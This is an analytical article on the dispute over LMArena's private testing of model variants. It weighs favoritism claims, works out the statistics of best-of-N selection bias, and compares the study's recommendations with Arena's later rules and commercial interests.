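The study's most serious charge is favoritism. Singh and colleagues write that LMArena let "a handful of preferred providers" test many variants while others did not know they could. LMArena answered that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, if LMArena has capacity, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It added that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI.

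The nine tests are good evidence that Arena did not turn Cohere away, but they do little to show that everyone had the same opportunity. Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024 but, by the researchers' account, ran no private tests until it asked and learned about the practice. Some of the nine tests were also part of the study that Arena was answering. The published policy did not mention parallel tests, so a company relying on it could easily have missed that they were possible.

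The audit found no private models from academic labs, and Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that only certain providers knew about the option. It might also mean that universities have fewer versions to compare and less reason to keep them secret. Smaller companies also took part, since Reka and StepFun each had a model in testing. The study does not name any provider that asked to test several variants and was refused.

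The evidence for unequal knowledge and very unequal use of private testing is therefore stronger than the evidence for deliberate exclusion. Even if every provider knows the rule, the condition "as long as we have capacity" lets Arena choose whose requests to meet when it can't meet them all. A public limit on variants per provider, which the researchers recommend, would remove much of that discretion.

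Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research division, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. A ninth was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. The study discloses Cohere's submissions and explains that they prompted the research. Arena was defending the leaderboard its reputation depends on. The authors' interests matter least for the audit, because the study lists every codename with the number of replies behind it and invites providers to correct mistakes. The training experiment is harder for outsiders to check because it used a private Cohere dataset.

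## How much private testing raises a published score

Best-of-N selection, in which a provider tests several variants and publishes only the best score, tends to overstate the winning model's ability. Each score contains chance error. These errors average about zero across all the variants, but the winner's error is usually positive because a lucky variant is more likely to win.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which proposes a correction for AI leaderboards, connects this to the winner's curse. Researchers first documented the pattern in auctions for oil leases, where the winner was often the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

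Singh and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the variants are equally strong, and let F(x) be the probability that one of them scores x or lower. The best score is x or lower only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N if the errors are independent. Unless F(x) is 0 or 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the best of N is more likely to have a high score than any single variant. The difference in expected score is

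E[best of N] − E[one variant] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The expected increase in the published score is positive whenever the provider tests at least two variants (N ≥ 2) and the scores contain any luck. Singh and colleagues describe the problem as a violation of the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling, which is slightly misleading because the votes on each variant can be an unbiased sample. The bias appears when the provider chooses which score to publish.

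### Identical variants

Suppose a provider submits the same model N times under different codenames, so the scores differ only by chance. If the model's opponents are as strong as it is, the standard deviation of each score (the typical size of the error) is about 347.4/√n after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues multiply this by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, and get a bias of 17.7 points. Their approximation overshoots unless the number of variants is extremely large. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about 14 points. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave about 11. Ties may explain part of the difference, since the formula treats every vote as a win or a loss, while a tie counts as half a win and adds less noise.

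The exact method gives these biases for other numbers of identical variants:

| Identical variants | Bias with 1,000 votes each | Bias with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

After the first few variants, testing more adds little to the score. Going from 27 variants (the number of Meta models in the 2025 audit) to 50 adds less than 2 points if each gets 3,000 votes. The number of votes makes a bigger difference. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the study's simulation, assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but according to Arena's reply to the study, it had been listing models after 2,000. Its 2026 minimum is 1,000.

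A 14-point lead means winning only 52% of battles, but it can change a model's rank considerably. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena beat the 20th in 58% of battles. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place, so a model that gained 14 points by luck could rise four or five places.

Hays and colleagues also prove that a provider can gain from submitting copies of a model even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They compare each copy to another lottery ticket. An extra copy helps most when the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, because more copies don't help a model that has no chance. In their setting every copy appears on the public leaderboard, whereas a provider that tests privately can hide the losing ones, but the gain from luck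 arises in the same way.

This luck fades if Arena keeps collecting votes after the release. The fresh votes weren't used to choose the winner, so their average error is zero. If a variant won with 3,000 votes and a 14-point bias, adding 3,000 fresh votes cuts the bias to 7 points, and adding 27,000 instead cuts it to 1.4. Arena is right that the bias tends toward zero. This can happen quickly for a popular model. Gemini-Exp-1114, for example, collected more than 6,000 votes in a week. But it held the lead for less than a week, and the score a company advertises at launch contains the most luck.

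### Variants that really differ

Providers rarely have a reason to test identical copies. Suppose instead that a provider has 50 variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each receives 3,000 votes. Real differences and luck together give the measured scores a standard deviation of

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21.0

The best of the 50 will, on average, score 2.25 × 21.0 ≈ 47 points above the average variant.

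About 43 points of this lead come from real strength with Arena's voters and 4 from luck. True strength accounts for 20²/21.0², or 91%, of the variance in the measured scores, and when both strength and luck follow a normal distribution, the same share of the winner's expected lead is real. Neither side has published this split, but it follows from the study's own assumptions. Luck adds less here than the 14 points in the identical case because real differences in strength now mostly determine the winner.

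Singh and colleagues put the lead in this example at about 56 points, again using the approximation, and count all of it as bias. They compare the winner with the average variant, so most of this bias remains however many votes Arena collects. Arena compares the winner's score with its own true strength, so it counts only the 4 points due to luck as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the study mixes up the two parts, and that helping providers select their best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

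Arena's definition is better for judging whether a published score overstates the model behind it. If the provider releases the winning variant, its users get a stronger model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters.

### What remains of the objection

The study's case is stronger in comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies have equally good sets of variants, with the same 20-point spread. One tests 27 on Arena and releases the highest-scoring one, while the other picks one at random. The first company's model will lead by about 42 points on average, and about 38 of those points will reflect a real difference between the models. Its model is better, but only because the company had more chances to find out which variant voters liked. If the second company tested three variants, the expected gap would shrink to about 24 points. In practice, in-house tests would also help the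 second company choose, so the first company's advantage would be smaller.

Singh and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's provider could test several variants. Arena could reply that the winning variant deserved its place, which is a good defense of the score but doesn't help a reader who uses the leaderboard to judge which company is better at building models. The defense also depends on every provider having the same opportunity to test, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

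The other problem is that the 43 points measure strength only with Arena's voters. If the variants' strengths with those voters and with a company's customers had the same spread but a correlation of 0.5, a real 43-point advantage on Arena would mean an advantage of about 21 points with the customers. If the correlation were negative, choosing the Arena winner would give customers a worse model than choosing at random. Meta's chat version of Maverick did much better on Arena than the version people could download, so tuning for Arena's voters can make a large difference.

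Arena considers private testing a legitimate way to find the variant that best fits users' expectations, according to The Decoder. This is reasonable for a general chatbot but less convincing for a model that companies will mostly use to process documents or run long programming tasks, because few of Arena's voters test for those uses.

### Two versions of the simulation

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, from April 2025, included a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points, the best-known number in this part of the dispute. Arena objected that the simulation had nothing to do with its site. The researchers had drawn scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and a spread they chose, and that spread determined the size of the gain.

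For the second version, Singh and colleagues simulated individual battles and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them. The simulated gain is now about 50 points for 20 variants. This answers part of Arena's criticism, but the researchers still had to assume how much the variants differ in strength. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the variants' measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce a gain of 50, and about 54 to produce a gain of 100. With 3,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only 6 points, so almost all of the spread in either case comes from the assumed differences in true strength.

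The summary box at the start of the second version's section on private testing still gives a figure from the first version, a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. This contradicts the gain of 50 points for 20 variants given a few pages later. The lower figure is the better one to quote, with a note that it combines luck with real improvement.

### The Aya Vision experiment

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two pairs of Cohere's Aya Vision models, which accept images as well as text. One pair consisted of two copies of the small 8-billion-parameter model, and they did not tell Arena that the copies were identical. The other pair consisted of two different variants of the 32-billion-parameter model. Cohere had rated both variants as strong candidates for release, based on its own tests.

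| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies (8B) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants (32B) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 38 | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. With margins this wide, the difference between two copies has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 or more would occur in over a quarter of such experiments. Arena complained that the first version of the study left out the margins of error, which the second version includes, and that the two intervals overlap. Even when the intervals overlap, a provider that publishes the higher of the two scores benefits from luck. With about 1,000 votes per copy, roughly what these margins imply, that benefit averages 6 points.

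The 38-point gap between the different variants is probably at least partly real. Its margin of error is about ±34 points, so the true difference could be from about 4 points to more than 70. The study describes these scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models", which may mean the researchers chose the moment when the gap was widest. If so, the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

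Two pairs can't show how much a provider gains by testing 20 or 50 variants. That gain depends mainly on how much the true strengths of a provider's candidates typically differ, and one pair is compatible with almost any answer. Cohere understandably limited the experiment to save voters' time. Arena has results from hundreds of unreleased models and could settle much of the argument by publishing the typical spread between one provider's variants, without naming the provider.

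### The recommendations and Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation | Did Arena adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | No. Providers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena shares the results with them privately. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No. Providers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints". |
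| Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | No. Arena may retire a model when, for example, a newer one in the same series exists. |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores, without favoring large providers | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often. |
| Publish a complete list of retired models | Yes. |

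Arena also added the preliminary score, which was not among the five. In its reply to the study, Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A provider with 10 identical variants could therefore have gained about 10 points by luck without receiving the label. The 2026 policy covers any score that rests on votes from before release. The label now stays until there are "enough" fresh votes, but Arena does not specify how many.

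The preliminary label warns readers during the period when luck affects a score most. Arena's policy does not require it to discard the earlier votes, so some of the bias can remain after the label is gone. If a model has 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the original bias remains. Calculating the score from fresh votes alone would remove all of this bias, but Arena would have to wait longer for a precise result. Fresh votes, however many, do not remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to Arena's voters or by testing more variants than a rival.

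The label also omits how many variants the provider tried. Singh and colleagues wanted providers to disclose this number, and without it outsiders can't estimate how much to subtract from a score for luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a provider could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Closely related models tend to get the same test questions wrong, so each additional one adds less chance of a lucky score. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

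Yang and Chen mainly examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model answers the same fixed questions. In 391 of 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even without hidden testing. On Arena, different voters judge the variants on different requests, so the variants' errors are probably closer to independent, and the similarity of the variants does less to limit the effect of luck.

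Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no limit on submissions. Each provider would rank its own models, and if the votes contradicted that order, the models involved would all receive the lowest of their scores. A provider with two identical copies would have to rank one of them first, and would gain nothing if the other had better luck. This works for models on the public leaderboard, provided the provider can't see the votes before it ranks them. To cover private tests, Arena would have to include the hidden variants in the calculation, and so far it has kept them out.

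The main change in Arena's later, undated policy is to restrict the leaderboard to models that come directly from their developers and are available worldwide.

### Arena's commercial interest

Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses the community's feedback to analyze how models perform, in September 2025. Its annualized revenue more than tripled from $30 million between January and June 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Announcing the investment, it said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it had begun to fill that role.

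Arena sells evaluations to the industry it ranks. This gives it a reason to avoid rules that large AI companies would dislike, such as a limit on privately tested variants or compulsory publication of bad scores. It also has a strong reason to protect the leaderboard's reputation, since few companies would pay for evaluations from a source they didn't trust. This isn't evidence that paying customers get better scores, but outsiders can't fully check. Arena has made its ranking software public, but it releases only a fraction of its data and leaves out the private battles.
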